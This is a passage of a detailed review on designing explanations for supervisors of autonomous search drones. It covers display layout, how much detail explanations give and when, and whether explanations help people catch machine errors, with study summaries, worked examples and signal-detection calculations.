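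A single box could show the software's claim that it found a person, the drone's number and height, and the camera frame the claim is based on, with the shape outlined. The supervisor could then compare the claim with the picture, and might see that the software mistook a sheep for a person. She would still need the map to direct the team.

*Information Access Effort* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) describes how the effort of looking from one place to another grows with the distance between them. People can take in two items about 3 degrees apart without moving their eyes. Up to about 20 to 25 degrees, they need to move only their eyes, and beyond that they have to turn their heads. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 25 degrees is about 28 centimetres, so a supervisor with one monitor can mostly manage with eye movements alone.

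People avoid even small efforts to look up information. Warden and colleagues cite a 2004 study of a simulated programming task, in which people preferred to rely on imperfect memory even when they could have found the answer with a mouse click or a glance. A supervisor might likewise trust her memory of drone 3's height after the drone has descended.

In their own experiment, 26 students wore an augmented-reality headset and made judgements about numbers that appeared up to 50 degrees from where they were looking. In the harder task, they had to work out the difference between two numbers. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, greater distance did not make the students slower or less accurate overall, apparently because they turned their heads and saw the far number clearly. Errors did rise between 2 and 16 degrees, where the students seldom turned their heads, but the evidence for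 this increase is weak.

The students had at most two numbers to compare and did not have to work out which machine each belonged to. On the moor, finding the right video and matching it to the right drone may take more effort than looking back and forth between them.

### Information that people use together

The best-known theory of clustering in display design is the proximity compatibility principle. According to *The Proximity Compatibility Principle* (Wickens and Carswell, 1995), displays "relevant to a common task or mental operation" should be close together. An item that people need to read by itself should stand apart from the others. Closeness can mean more than distance, because items also seem to belong together if they share a colour or format, or form a single object. For example, an aircraft's artificial horizon uses one moving line to show both pitch and bank.

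The principle limits the advice to spread information across the senses. In *The Limits of Multiple Resource Theory in Display Formatting*, Wickens, Boles and colleagues argue that separate formats lose their advantage when people have to combine the items into one mental model, and report two experiments that support this. So speaking drone 3's claim aloud might help little if the supervisor then has to compare it with a picture.

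An early test gave the principle only partial support. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) reports three experiments in which students saw a set of dials for 1.5 seconds. Three of the dials showed an aircraft's airspeed, bank and flap setting. The students usually had to combine these three readings to judge how likely the aircraft was to stall, but sometimes they had to recall only one reading. The experiments varied the dials' spacing and colours.

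In the first two experiments, the screen also showed two irrelevant dials. The students judged the risk of a stall most accurately when the three useful dials were furthest apart, the opposite of what the principle predicts. Andre and Wickens attribute this to the irrelevant dials.

| Arrangement of the three useful dials | Average distance from the irrelevant dials | Overall accuracy in the second experiment |
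|---|---|---|
| Close together | 9.5 cm | Middle |
| Intermediate | 7.7 cm | Worst |
| Far apart | 11.3 cm | Best |

When the researchers removed the irrelevant dials in the third experiment, the distance between the useful ones made no reliable difference. Keeping irrelevant dials away from the useful ones seems to have mattered more than putting the useful ones close together.

The results for colour fitted the principle better. In the first experiment, students made the combined judgement more slowly when the three dials had different colours. In the second, they found it harder to recall a single reading when the dials were all the same colour. The expected improvement in combining readings from same-coloured dials was too small to be reliable, but each experiment had only eight to ten students.

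Colour can link related items without moving them, which is useful because one item may belong to several groups. The supervisor needs drone 3's height to judge what its camera can see, and she needs to compare it with the other drones' heights to judge whether any of them might collide. Putting everything about drone 3 in one box makes the first judgement easier and the second harder. DroneResponse uses colour to link each drone's icon to its status panel, although some workers in the drone study had trouble matching them.

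An experiment in *Spatial Layout of Displayed Information* (1993) also supports the principle for distance. Placing information farther apart made people less accurate, but only on complex questions that required them to combine it. The researchers concluded that searching the display interferes with working memory, which people also need to combine what they find. This may be why distance did so little harm in the tasks with two numbers or three dials. A supervisor checking one of four drones has more to hold in mind, so clustering may help her more.

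### Split attention in learning

Research on learning has led to similar advice. In the split-attention effect, people learn less from two sources they have to combine, such as a diagram and its text, because the sources are apart. According to cognitive load theory, searching and matching take up working memory, which leaves less for understanding.

Chandler and Sweller (1992), in *The split-attention effect as a factor in the design of instruction*, report two experiments. In one, trainees learned a programming language for engineering. Those whose instructions put the text within the diagrams did better than those with conventional instructions. In the other, students read research reports in psychology and education, which usually separate passages that refer to each other. Students who read a version with those passages together spent less time on it and did better on the test.

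The evidence that putting related information together helps is stronger than the evidence that it does so by reducing cognitive load. Zhang (2024) cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which most of the studies that measured cognitive load did not confirm that separated materials increase it. Putting information together may help for some other reason, or the measures may be too crude to detect the added load. A study of clustered explanations should therefore test what supervisors know and how fast they can check it, rather than rely on workload ratings alone.

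Integration also helps less when each source makes sense by itself. Learners may do better without a text that only repeats what a diagram shows (the redundancy effect). By this reasoning, the box for drone 3 should contain the claim and the camera frame, because she needs both to check the report. It should leave out the change in speed if the status panel already shows it and it doesn't help her judge whether the shape is a person.

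These experiments tested people on material that stayed the same while they studied it. A supervisor has to understand events that continue while she reads, so reading even a well-integrated box could make her miss something elsewhere.

### The box in the drone study

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang added clustering to the DroneResponse design after one of the 26 students complained that the information needed to understand an explanation was scattered across the screen. The student suggested enlarging or highlighting the drone's camera view when an event occurred. The researchers instead put camera frames into the explanation box, expecting people to need less time to check a report, but they did not say how long anyone took.

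The box with the detailed explanation also added text and pictures, so its worse results do not show that clustering failed. A fair test would show all participants the same text and pictures, in one box for half of them and spread across the screen for the others.

The direct evidence that clustering helps is a few comments from workers who looked at the pictures in the box instead of the live video. Workers mentioned trouble switching between the map and the side panel only four times across all five videos: twice for the minimal video, once for the detailed one, and once for the one with the mechanical failure. That is far too few mentions to show that the box reduced the problem.

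The study gives better evidence that checking several video feeds is hard. When only one drone reported an event, more than 80 per cent of workers looked at its video or mentioned wanting to. When two drones reported events in the matched videos, only about 20 per cent said they had watched both feeds. Time pressure may explain much of the drop, but a box that made each check quicker would help with time pressure too. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did not give separate figures for videos with and without the box, so it is unclear whether the box helped.

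### Tests closer to supervision

Some evidence comes from a display that Jamieson developed for the petrochemical industry in 2007, described in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019). The display grouped information by the plant's physical parts, their functions and the operator's tasks. People who used it performed better and diagnosed faults better than people who used the existing display. However, the grouping may not have caused the improvement, because the design method Jamieson followed determines what information a display contains as well as how to arrange it.

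Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, based on papers from 2023 and 2024, reports an experiment in which 34 navigators used displays for an autonomous ship's collision-avoidance system. The displays' transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload. The experiment concerned how much of the system's reasoning the navigators could see, so it does not show whether the same information works better in one place.

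Aviation has more direct comparisons. A head-up display shows flight information in the pilot's view of the outside world, while a head-down display shows it on the instrument panel. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled studies that compared the two displays when both showed equivalent information. The head-up display was better for most tasks. According to Warden and colleagues' summary, its advantage was greater when people had to combine the display with the outside view, such as when a symbol pointed to an object on the runway.

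Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) later found a similar pattern in a meta-analysis of 17 studies, *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Cost and Benefits of Overlay versus Separate Displays*. People combined information from two sources faster, and no less accurately, when one lay over the other. When they had to attend to only one source, they were more accurate with separate displays. This is the best evidence for the proximity compatibility principle, but overlaying images is a more extreme change than moving a camera frame next to a sentence.

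Recent work has mostly clarified the drawbacks. In *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays* (August 2025), Warden, Wickens and colleagues had students wear a headset that showed a map either over a landscape or beside it. Some questions required them to find a camouflaged soldier or vehicle in the landscape and others required them to read the map, but none required both.

With the map over the landscape, the students made more errors searching the landscape but fewer reading the map. They also took 7.90 seconds on average to answer, compared with 7.45 seconds when the images were side by side. Warden and colleagues write in their discussion that the headset, which made the map appear nearer than the landscape, eliminated any loss of speed or accuracy. Their results contradict this, since the delay of nearly half a second is about as long as the one they had found earlier on a flat screen.

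In the robot experiment by Qu and colleagues, people did have to relate a display to their surroundings. The graphics seemed to help them locate the robot but not understand what it was doing. Putting related information in one place may therefore make it easier to find without making it easier to understand.

### What a box can hide

A box that opens over the map may cover another drone or the power line in its path. Moving the box to an empty part of the screen would avoid this, but clutter can do harm even when it covers nothing. In the 2025 headset experiment, the researchers made sure the map never hid a target, but people still missed more targets with the map in front. Errors and delays also increased as the map became more crowded. If boxes open for several drones at once, they clutter the screen, and the supervisor has to search for the one that matters.

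She may also look at the box for too long. In a meta-analysis by Fadden and colleagues, pilots using head-up displays were worse at detecting events on the final approach to landing, but only when the events were completely unexpected. Fadden and colleagues describe this as a form of cognitive tunnelling. It is a serious drawback for supervisors, whose job is largely to notice unexpected events.

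The firefighters who helped design DroneResponse said that once they had detected a victim, they wanted to focus all their attention on that person. A clustered box would suit them then, but somebody would still need to watch the other three drones. A team could give the box to one person and the map to another. A lone supervisor would need to be able to close the box quickly and see alerts from the other drones while it is open.

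The hardest problem is that the system that made the claim also selects the frame shown in the box as evidence. In one recording that the students watched, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. If the system chose the frame that looked most like a person, the supervisor might easily make the same mistake, whereas a few seconds of video might show the ball rolling. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) studied a related danger in headsets whose cues help people find targets but are occasionally wrong.

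The box could include frames from before and after the detection, or an image from a second camera, and open the right drone's live video with one click. This would keep most of the convenience and give the supervisor evidence beyond what the software selected to support its claim. It would not help her find a person the software had missed, because a drone that detects nobody would not open a box. DroneResponse also reserves the box for decisions the drone is unsure of, so she would still have to check a confident but wrong report across the map, the panel and the video.

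## How much should an explanation say, and when?

After deciding where drone 3's explanation will appear, a designer has to choose how many facts to include and when the supervisor should see them. Experiments suggest that giving the reason for a decision often helps, while predictions and estimates of uncertainty help less reliably. Few studies have tested when an explanation should arrive, and they mostly measured trust or annoyance rather than awareness.

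### Effort saved and effort spent

An explanation can save the supervisor the effort of working something out herself, but reading it also takes effort. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* describes both effects. People have less to guess when a robot gives the cause of an abnormal road condition, but they have more to process when it explains a decision at great length.

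A rough calculation shows when the saving is larger. Let p be the chance that the supervisor would have looked for the answer herself, w the time it would have taken her, and r the time she needs to read the message. On average, the message saves time if

p × w > r

Suppose a supervisor reads four words a second and would need 15 seconds with the camera and the weather forecast to find out why drone 3 has descended. The six-word explanation "Mist detected: flying lower and slower" takes 1.5 seconds to read, so showing it at every such descent saves time overall if she would otherwise have looked into more than one in ten. A 39-word version takes nearly ten seconds to read, and saves time only if she would have looked into more than about two in three.

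A message can be worth the time it takes to read if it answers a question the supervisor should have asked but didn't. But ten seconds of reading matter more when another drone needs her attention. Wang and colleagues point out that mental demand rises suddenly when supervisors have to intervene quickly, which is also when explanations of emergencies tend to arrive.

### Actions, reasons and predictions

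Many experiments on the amount of information use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues published in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. It adapts Endsley's three levels to what a display should show about an agent, meaning a machine or program that pursues goals by itself. In the case of drone 3, the messages might be:

| Level | What the display shows | Message |
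|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals, current state, actions and plans | "Searching western valley. Descending to 35 metres." |
| 2 | Its reasoning, including the limits it has to work within | "Mist hides the ground from the camera at 60 metres." |
| 3 | Its predictions and how uncertain they are | "Search will probably finish 10 minutes late. Mist may reach drone 4." |

Displays based on the model usually add each level to the previous one, so a supervisor who sees the predictions also sees the actions and the reasons. However, Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, notes that Chen and colleagues did not consider all three levels necessary in every situation. When time is short, people may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. If a motor is failing, the message could be "Landing now, will come down near the road",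 with no explanation of the fault.

The event-action pair falls between two levels, because "Flying lower and slower" is an action and "Mist detected" is part of the reasoning. So when an experiment finds that giving the reasoning helps, the benefit may come from stating the event. In one experiment that Bhaskara describes, a program advised people who were guiding a convoy. The shortest message was "Change to convoy path recommended". A longer one added that the area had dense fog, which the drone researchers would call an event. The longest also said how long ago the fog was reported, for example one hour. The researchers thought this made the situation more ambiguous, presumably because people had to wonder whether the fog was still there.

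Bhaskara reviewed this experiment and four others that compared different amounts of information. Giving people reasons generally improved their performance. In a study by Mercado and colleagues, people accepted 87 per cent of good recommendations when they saw the reasons for the recommended plan, 11 percentage points more than when they did not. When they also saw information about uncertainty, they accepted 89 per cent, but this further rise could be chance. In two of the five studies, including the one with the convoy, extra information made performance worse. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when people saw reasons and predictions but not when they also saw uncertainty.

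Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the model, report in a summary of two of their simulation projects that performance improved consistently as agents became more transparent. Bhaskara's review found mixed results, but it covers a wider set of experiments and is a better guide to what a designer can expect.

### Three lengths of explanation for an automated car

Avetisyan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than most in this field, randomly assigning 340 American drivers to seven groups that watched videos of an automated car. One group received no explanations. The others received a short, medium or long explanation, as text alone or as text with speech. In one video, the short explanation was "Running pedestrian detected". The medium one added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and the long one also gave a 90 per cent risk of hitting a pedestrian. The three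 lengths correspond to Endsley's levels of perception, comprehension and projection. None of these explanations described what the car was doing.

| Measure | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested awareness, compared with no explanation | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Trust, compared with no explanation | No reliable difference | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Workload, compared with no explanation | No reliable difference | Higher | No reliable difference |
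| Satisfaction with text alone | Higher than for long | Higher than for long | Lowest |

Awareness scores did not differ reliably among the three explanation lengths. People who received an explanation scored higher than those who received none, but that result is less informative because the explanations apparently contained some of the test answers. If the test questions resembled the practice ones, the long explanation contained an extra answer, about what would happen next, yet people who received it scored no better. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the medium explanation was already enough for people to work out the danger. People given the long explanation may also have stopped reading it.

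People trusted the car most with the medium explanation, but length accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in trust. The long explanation also mentioned a 90 per cent risk of hitting someone, which would probably make people trust a car less whatever the length of the message.

Only the medium explanation produced a reliably higher workload than no explanation. The long one contained the same information plus a one-sentence prediction, so the amount of reading does not explain the result. Avetisyan and colleagues think that people who received the medium explanation were actively interpreting the situation, which would be a good thing in a supervisor. This does not explain why adding a prediction would reduce the effort, unless it saved people from making their own. But workload did not differ reliably between the medium and long explanations, so the prediction may not have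 reduced effort at all.

Adding speech to the text raised awareness scores slightly, accounting for about 1 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 25 per cent for the type of explanation. It made no reliable difference to trust. People were more satisfied with the long explanation if they could hear it as well as read it, but seemed to prefer text alone for the shorter ones. Speech may be most welcome when there is a lot to take in. However, these participants were watching a single car and had no other task, whereas a supervisor might have to listen to an explanation from one drone while reading about another.

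### A US Army experiment that found no clear gain in awareness

*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested Chen's model on three groups of 15 students who monitored a simulated ground robot travelling with soldiers. The first group saw only icons for the robot's current state, such as its battery level. The second also saw zones that could help or endanger the robot, which explained changes in its state. The third saw all of this, plus predictions of the robot's final state and signs of uncertainty about the hazards.

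The three groups scored similarly on the four questions used to compare them all, averaging 78 per cent with the simplest display, 78 with the middle one and 76 with the fullest. Their workload ratings were also similar, at 38, 37 and 41. On one of the trust questionnaires, ratings rose during the experiment only in the group with the middle display, but follow-up comparisons found no reliable differences between particular groups. When asked which parts of the display had been useful, 11 of the 15 people with the middle display named the zones. Of the 15 with the fullest display, only three named the zones, 12 named the basic icons and nobody mentioned the predictions. People with more to look at seem to have relied on the simplest part of the display.

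But the researchers left out the questions that people with the simplest display had no way to answer. One of these asked why the robot's resources had fallen. That group scored 31 per cent on it, compared with about 86 per cent for the group shown zones and 79 per cent for the group shown both zones and predictions. Leaving the question out was fair to the first group, but it removed a question where being given reasons was most likely to help.

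None of the eight questions were about the future, so the experiment could not have shown that predictions improved projection. One question was about how many times the participant had stopped to answer questions, which a supervisor doesn't need to know. Each group also had only 15 people. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against giving reasons and hardly any evidence against giving predictions.

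### Does transparency help without adding workload?

The broadest evidence comes from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), which reviews 17 suitable studies, the oldest from 2014, that compared different amounts of transparency in safety-critical work. The results generally favoured transparency but depended on the task. People who supervised a machine and could intervene tended to have better awareness and performance, with the same or a lower workload. There was no clear pattern for people who only watched, like the students in the Army experiment.

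This is encouraging for supervisors, but only five of the studies involved supervising, and most of the good results came from two teams. One team worked on displays for controlling several drones, and the other, Skraaning and Jamieson, ran three experiments with licensed operators of nuclear plants. When displays showed the activity of automatic equipment beside the equipment itself, operators reported a lower workload and responded faster to problems. Operators also rated their awareness higher when spoken messages included both what had failed and why, but not when the messages included only what had failed.

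In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, a single automated system ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators reported no extra workload, but they detected fewer problems and checked the system's information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators may have been unable to monitor the plant and the automation at once. If so, a fuller explanation can do harm even when people report no extra workload.

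Another study in the review comes close to testing whether an event-action pair needs a reason. A robot gave messages such as "I see an obstacle on the right, so I am turning left". Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision made no difference to people's awareness. This is to be expected, because the reason for avoiding an obstacle is obvious. A drone's choice between two landing pads would be a better test.

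The conclusion that transparency does not add workload is also less certain than it sounds. Van de Merwe and colleagues compared which studies had found a rise, a fall or no effect, because the studies reported their statistics too differently to be pooled. One study had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a real increase, and 12 of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task. Still, only two studies found higher workload, and several found lower workload, which would be surprising if fuller displays usually took much more effort. The later ship experiment in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* found no effect on workload.

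### Explaining a choice by comparing it with another

People who ask why a machine did something often want to know why it did that instead of something else. A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with an alternative. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to produce such explanations for a ship's collision-avoidance system.

The system compares many possible routes. It gives each route seven separate costs, for things such as the risk of collision, breaking the traffic rules at sea, and departing from the planned course or speed. It then adds up the costs and chooses the route with the lowest total. To explain why it chose route A over route B, a program finds the cost f for which

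f(B) − f(A)

is largest. This is the cost on which the chosen route has its greatest advantage. The program then converts the cost into something a navigator would recognise, such as the closest distance to another vessel or the number of a traffic rule, and inserts it into a ready-made sentence.

In an invented example, a ship meets a ferry head-on, and the system proposes a turn to starboard (right). Only three of the costs differ between the routes:

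| Cost | Turn to starboard (chosen) | Keep to the original course | Turn to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 10 | 60 | 12 |
| Breaking traffic rules | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Leaving the planned course | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 25 | 60 | 57 |

The greatest advantage of turning to starboard over keeping to the original course is that the collision risk is 50 points lower, so the explanation might be "Passes the ferry at 400 metres instead of 60". Its greatest advantage over turning to port is 30 points for following the traffic rules, so the explanation would give the rule and leave out the small difference in collision risk.

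This keeps the explanation short and bases it on the costs that the system actually used, but it is one-sided. The supervisor would not learn from it that the turn to starboard also takes the ship off its planned course. A route with a lower total cost must have a lower cost on at least one item, so the program can always find an advantage to display, even when a good navigator would prefer the other route. Adding the chosen route's greatest disadvantage would take only one more line.

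Jose and colleagues showed the explanations to four experienced ship's officers, who watched four simulated encounters and accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less sure that the explanations contained enough information to make a decision. All four accepted the proposals in the first two encounters. In a later encounter, with two vessels approaching head-on, three declined because they wanted to contact the other vessels and take a route that broke a traffic rule.

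No group saw the same encounters without the explanations, so these decisions cannot show whether the explanations helped. The evidence about workload is also indirect, because Jose and colleagues inferred that it rose from the officers' answers about how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could be useful with several ships, and could even shorten reaction times. The researchers also warn that the novelty of the explanations may have raised the ratings. Their conclusion that contrastive explanations are effective is too strong for four people's opinions, but it makes sense that a comparison is most useful when the choice is difficult.

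The comparison also has to be with an alternative the supervisor is considering. The researchers picked the type of alternative for each encounter, and three of the four officers would have preferred to choose it themselves. One said that navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision, so comparing with slowing down was unnecessary. On the moor, the supervisor who wonders why a drone with a low battery is heading for pad 2 probably has the launch point in mind. "Landing at pad 2: launch point out of range" would answer her question in nine words.

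Experts may need even less explanation. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that highlighting the aircraft a program had treated as relevant could be enough to explain its behaviour to air traffic controllers. The controllers judged for themselves whether these were the right aircraft and whether the program's plan suited them, and they often found that it fell short of good controlling. A volunteer on her first search could not fill in the missing reasoning this way.

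### Is four pieces of information the limit?

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang advise designers to limit explanations to four critical pieces of information, because people in the drone study correctly reported four details on average, however many events there were. The psychologist George Miller's well-known estimate of short-term memory capacity is five to nine items. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang think their figure was lower mostly because the fast-changing situation was stressful and people had other things to remember.

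People recalled four details on average, but the researchers did not vary the number of items to find out when understanding began to suffer. The average might only reflect how many questions people had to answer or how much they bothered to write. It is also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. In the two videos with a single event, workers got 23 and 62.5 per cent of the mission's status right. If both percentages represented four correct details, there would have been about 17 details to report in one video and only about six in the other. The four details may come from a different set of answers, but the researchers do not explain how they counted them.

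Recall is also a poor measure of how much a screen should show, because a supervisor doesn't need to remember a drone's height if she can look at it again. Memory matters more when a message disappears, or when she has to combine facts from different parts of the screen.

It is also unclear what counts as one piece of information. "Mist detected: flying lower and slower" contains an event and two changes to the flight, which makes three pieces, or four if the supervisor also has to note which drone sent it. If the limit comes from her memory, it should apply to everything she is following, and two such messages would exceed it. If it applies to each explanation separately, four drones could send her 16 pieces at once. Keeping explanations short is good advice, but there is no good evidence for a cutoff at four pieces.

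### Before or after the action

Most of the evidence on timing comes from cars. Two studies cited by Avetisyan et al. found that people trusted a car more when it explained an action beforehand than afterwards (Haspiel et al., 2018; Du et al., 2019). Körber et al. (2018) explained takeover requests to drivers after they had taken control. These explanations did not reduce drivers' trust, and they improved their understanding of the system.

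Trust is not the same as awareness, but explaining early also has a practical advantage because it gives the supervisor time to intervene. A later explanation can still correct her mental model, and she can read it when nothing urgent is happening. A drone could therefore announce that it is about to land and explain the fault in full once it is on the ground.

To explain a manoeuvre early, a system has to predict its own decisions. Jose and colleagues' program simulates the movements of the ship and the vessels around it five seconds ahead, runs the route planner again, and repeats this until the planner first departs from the planned course or speed. The officers can then see the explanation before the ship turns. The program stops simulating at a set time limit because predictions are less reliable further ahead.

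Drone 4 could similarly report "Mist ahead, will descend in two minutes", which would give the supervisor time to notice the power line in its path. If the mist then drifted away, she would have read about a descent that never happened. If she received too many of these messages, she would learn to ignore them.

The best time to explain also depends on what the person is doing. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) had 41 people ride as passengers in a simulated driverless car. The passengers watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone. On some rides, the car announced every event immediately. On others, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the importance of the event and the passenger's activity. Passengers found the selective messages more appropriate and felt much less interrupted by them, and their trust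 did not differ between the two approaches.

The researchers had decided in advance what the car would do in each situation, so it did not work out the right moment itself. They also asked passengers for their opinions but did not test what the passengers knew about the ride. A passenger can safely miss a minor event, but a supervisor may need to know about it later. If a drone does not announce a small change of route, its status panel should at least show the change.

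Delaying a message is easier to justify than omitting it. Research that Hamid and colleagues review found that interruptions in the middle of a task cause more errors and annoyance than interruptions at a natural break. If the drone has already adapted to the mist, it could wait to report it until the supervisor has finished checking a possible sighting, but it would have to report a failing motor immediately.

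### Sent automatically or on request

DroneResponse sends explanations automatically. The ship's officers disagreed about when explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest that supervisors could request them. This would keep the screen clearer in simple encounters, but supervisors would have to realise that something needs explaining.

A machine could also explain itself when its action is likely to surprise someone. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) reports a study of robots that help clean a kitchen. The more an action surprised people, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred concise explanations that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances that had influenced its decision. The researchers then designed an algorithm to identify surprising actions, but have not yet tested it with real robots.

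Surprise is a less dependable guide to when a supervisor needs an explanation, because she has to notice an action before it can surprise her. If she missed drone 3's descent, she would not want an explanation, although she would need one more than someone who had seen it. A sensible compromise is to tell her automatically about each event and the system's response, and let her open the reasons and predictions when she wants them.

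### Matching the detail to the event

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend varying the amount of detail according to the drone's confidence, the possible harm to the mission, and what the screen already shows. They would explain a drone's decision to track a possible victim in more detail than another drone's response to the weather. When several events coincide, they would omit details and give priority to uncertain actions that could endanger the mission. Applied to the moor, and combined with what is known about timing, their advice might look like this:

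| Event | Drone's confidence | Harm if the drone is wrong | What the supervisor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist; the drone descends | High | Slower search | Event-action pair, at a convenient moment |
| Possible person; the drone starts tracking | Low | Wasted rescue or missed casualty | Pair and camera frames, immediately |
| Low battery; the drone heads for pad 2 | High | Drone is out of use for longer | Pair and the reason for not using the launch point |
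| Failing motor; the drone needs help | High | Crash | Alert, likely outcome and what she has to do, immediately |

These rules can conflict. If two drones each report a possible person with low confidence, the uncertainty calls for detailed explanations, but having two events calls for short ones. The display could show camera frames for the more urgent sighting and only a pair for the other, although the other might turn out to be the missing walker. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang acknowledge that prioritizing some explanations may leave supervisors unaware of other actions, but they consider this a necessary trade-off.

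People seemed to do better with the minimal explanations than with the detailed ones. But no group used a display that chose the amount of detail for each event, and no video had more than two events at once, so the results don't show whether such a display would be worth its drawbacks. A display that keeps changing how much it shows could also confuse supervisors, who would have to learn that a short message indicates high confidence and does not necessarily mean that the event is unimportant.

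Leaving detail out of an explanation because the software is confident is particularly risky. The software can be confident and wrong, as it was about the mist in the video with minimal explanations.

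## Do explanations help people notice the machine's mistakes?

If drone 3 mistakes a sheep for a person, its explanation will repeat the mistake. "Person detected: tracking" accurately describes what the software did, but the supervisor cannot tell from it whether anyone is there. Experiments suggest that explanations make people more willing to accept a machine's correct decisions but are much less reliable at helping them catch wrong ones. Explanations seem to work best when they give people one specific fact to check against another source.

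### Mistakes that are flagged, visible or silent

Tracking is the right response to a person in the heather, so the supervisor cannot find the mistake by looking for a flaw in the drone's reasoning. Her chance of finding it another way depends on what her screen shows.

| Mistake | Example on the moor | What reaches the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the machine | A drone cannot carry out its command to return | A request to take over |
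| Visible in the explanation | A drone reports a person, but its camera shows a sheep | A false message, and a picture that contradicts it |
| Silent failure | A drone flies over the missing walker and detects nobody | No message |

Flagged mistakes are the easiest to notice. When a mistake is not flagged, people can follow the machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the machine also missed (an error of omission) (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A message about a detection can at best prevent errors of commission, because no such message appears when the machine misses a problem.

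### False reports in the drone study

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put false reports in three of their five videos. When a drone correctly reported mist, crowd workers scored 62.5 per cent on a multiple-choice test of the mission's status. When a drone reported a person who was not there, they scored 23 per cent. Five of the seven experts also believed the person was there. In the minimal video with two events, only two experts noticed that the report of mist was false.

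Most of the workers knew what the drone had done, and most checked its video or wanted to, but some found it hard to recognise objects in it. The display showed no camera frame for them to examine because this drone's confidence was high.

The gap between 23 and 62.5 per cent probably exaggerates the effect of a false report. One video was about a small object on the ground and the other about mist, which is easier to see. The questions covered the event, the changes in flight and whether the drone's action was justified, so a worker could lose several marks through one false belief.

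Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone study cannot show that explanations "exacerbated" automation bias, as they conclude, because no group watched the same footage without explanations. People might have mistaken the object for a person anyway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure, which counts cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer. The drone study could not use this measure because nobody gave a judgement before seeing the drone's. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also suspect that time pressure made the bias worse, which is plausible, although *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence as mixed.

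Their conclusion may still be right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues that did have a suitable comparison. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations from an AI system. People were no more accurate with explanations than with only the system's answer and its confidence.

### Measuring sensitivity and bias

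A supervisor could catch every false report by rejecting all reports, but she would also abandon the missing walker. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore argues that a test must measure how well people catch errors together with how well they leave correct output alone. Signal detection theory does this with two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct reports that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong reports that the person accepts. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1.

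The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), measures sensitivity, or how well she tells correct reports from wrong ones. It is 0 if she accepts both equally often. The second, c, measures bias, and is negative if she leans towards accepting reports and positive if she leans towards rejecting them.

Suppose the drones report 100 sightings, of which 80 are people and 20 are sheep. The supervisor judges these with a simple display and later judges a similar set with a fuller one.

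| | Simple display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| True sightings accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| False sightings accepted | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| False sightings caught | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 |
| Bias, c | 0 | −0.22 |

She is now better at telling people from sheep, so her sensitivity has risen, and she accepts eight more of the true sightings than before. But she catches no more of the drones' mistakes, because she has also become more willing to say yes, and the two changes cancel out when the sighting is a sheep. If her bias had stayed at 0, the same sensitivity would have let her catch about 17 of the 20 false sightings while accepting about 68 of the true ones.

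A report that a display "improved accuracy" or "raised sensitivity" can therefore be true even if people catch no more mistakes.

### Two hundred recommendations

This is roughly what happened in an experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles. They had to consider how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use, while allowing for the importance of each factor and for conditions such as rain along the route. A program called the Recommender suggested one vehicle, and the students had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other.

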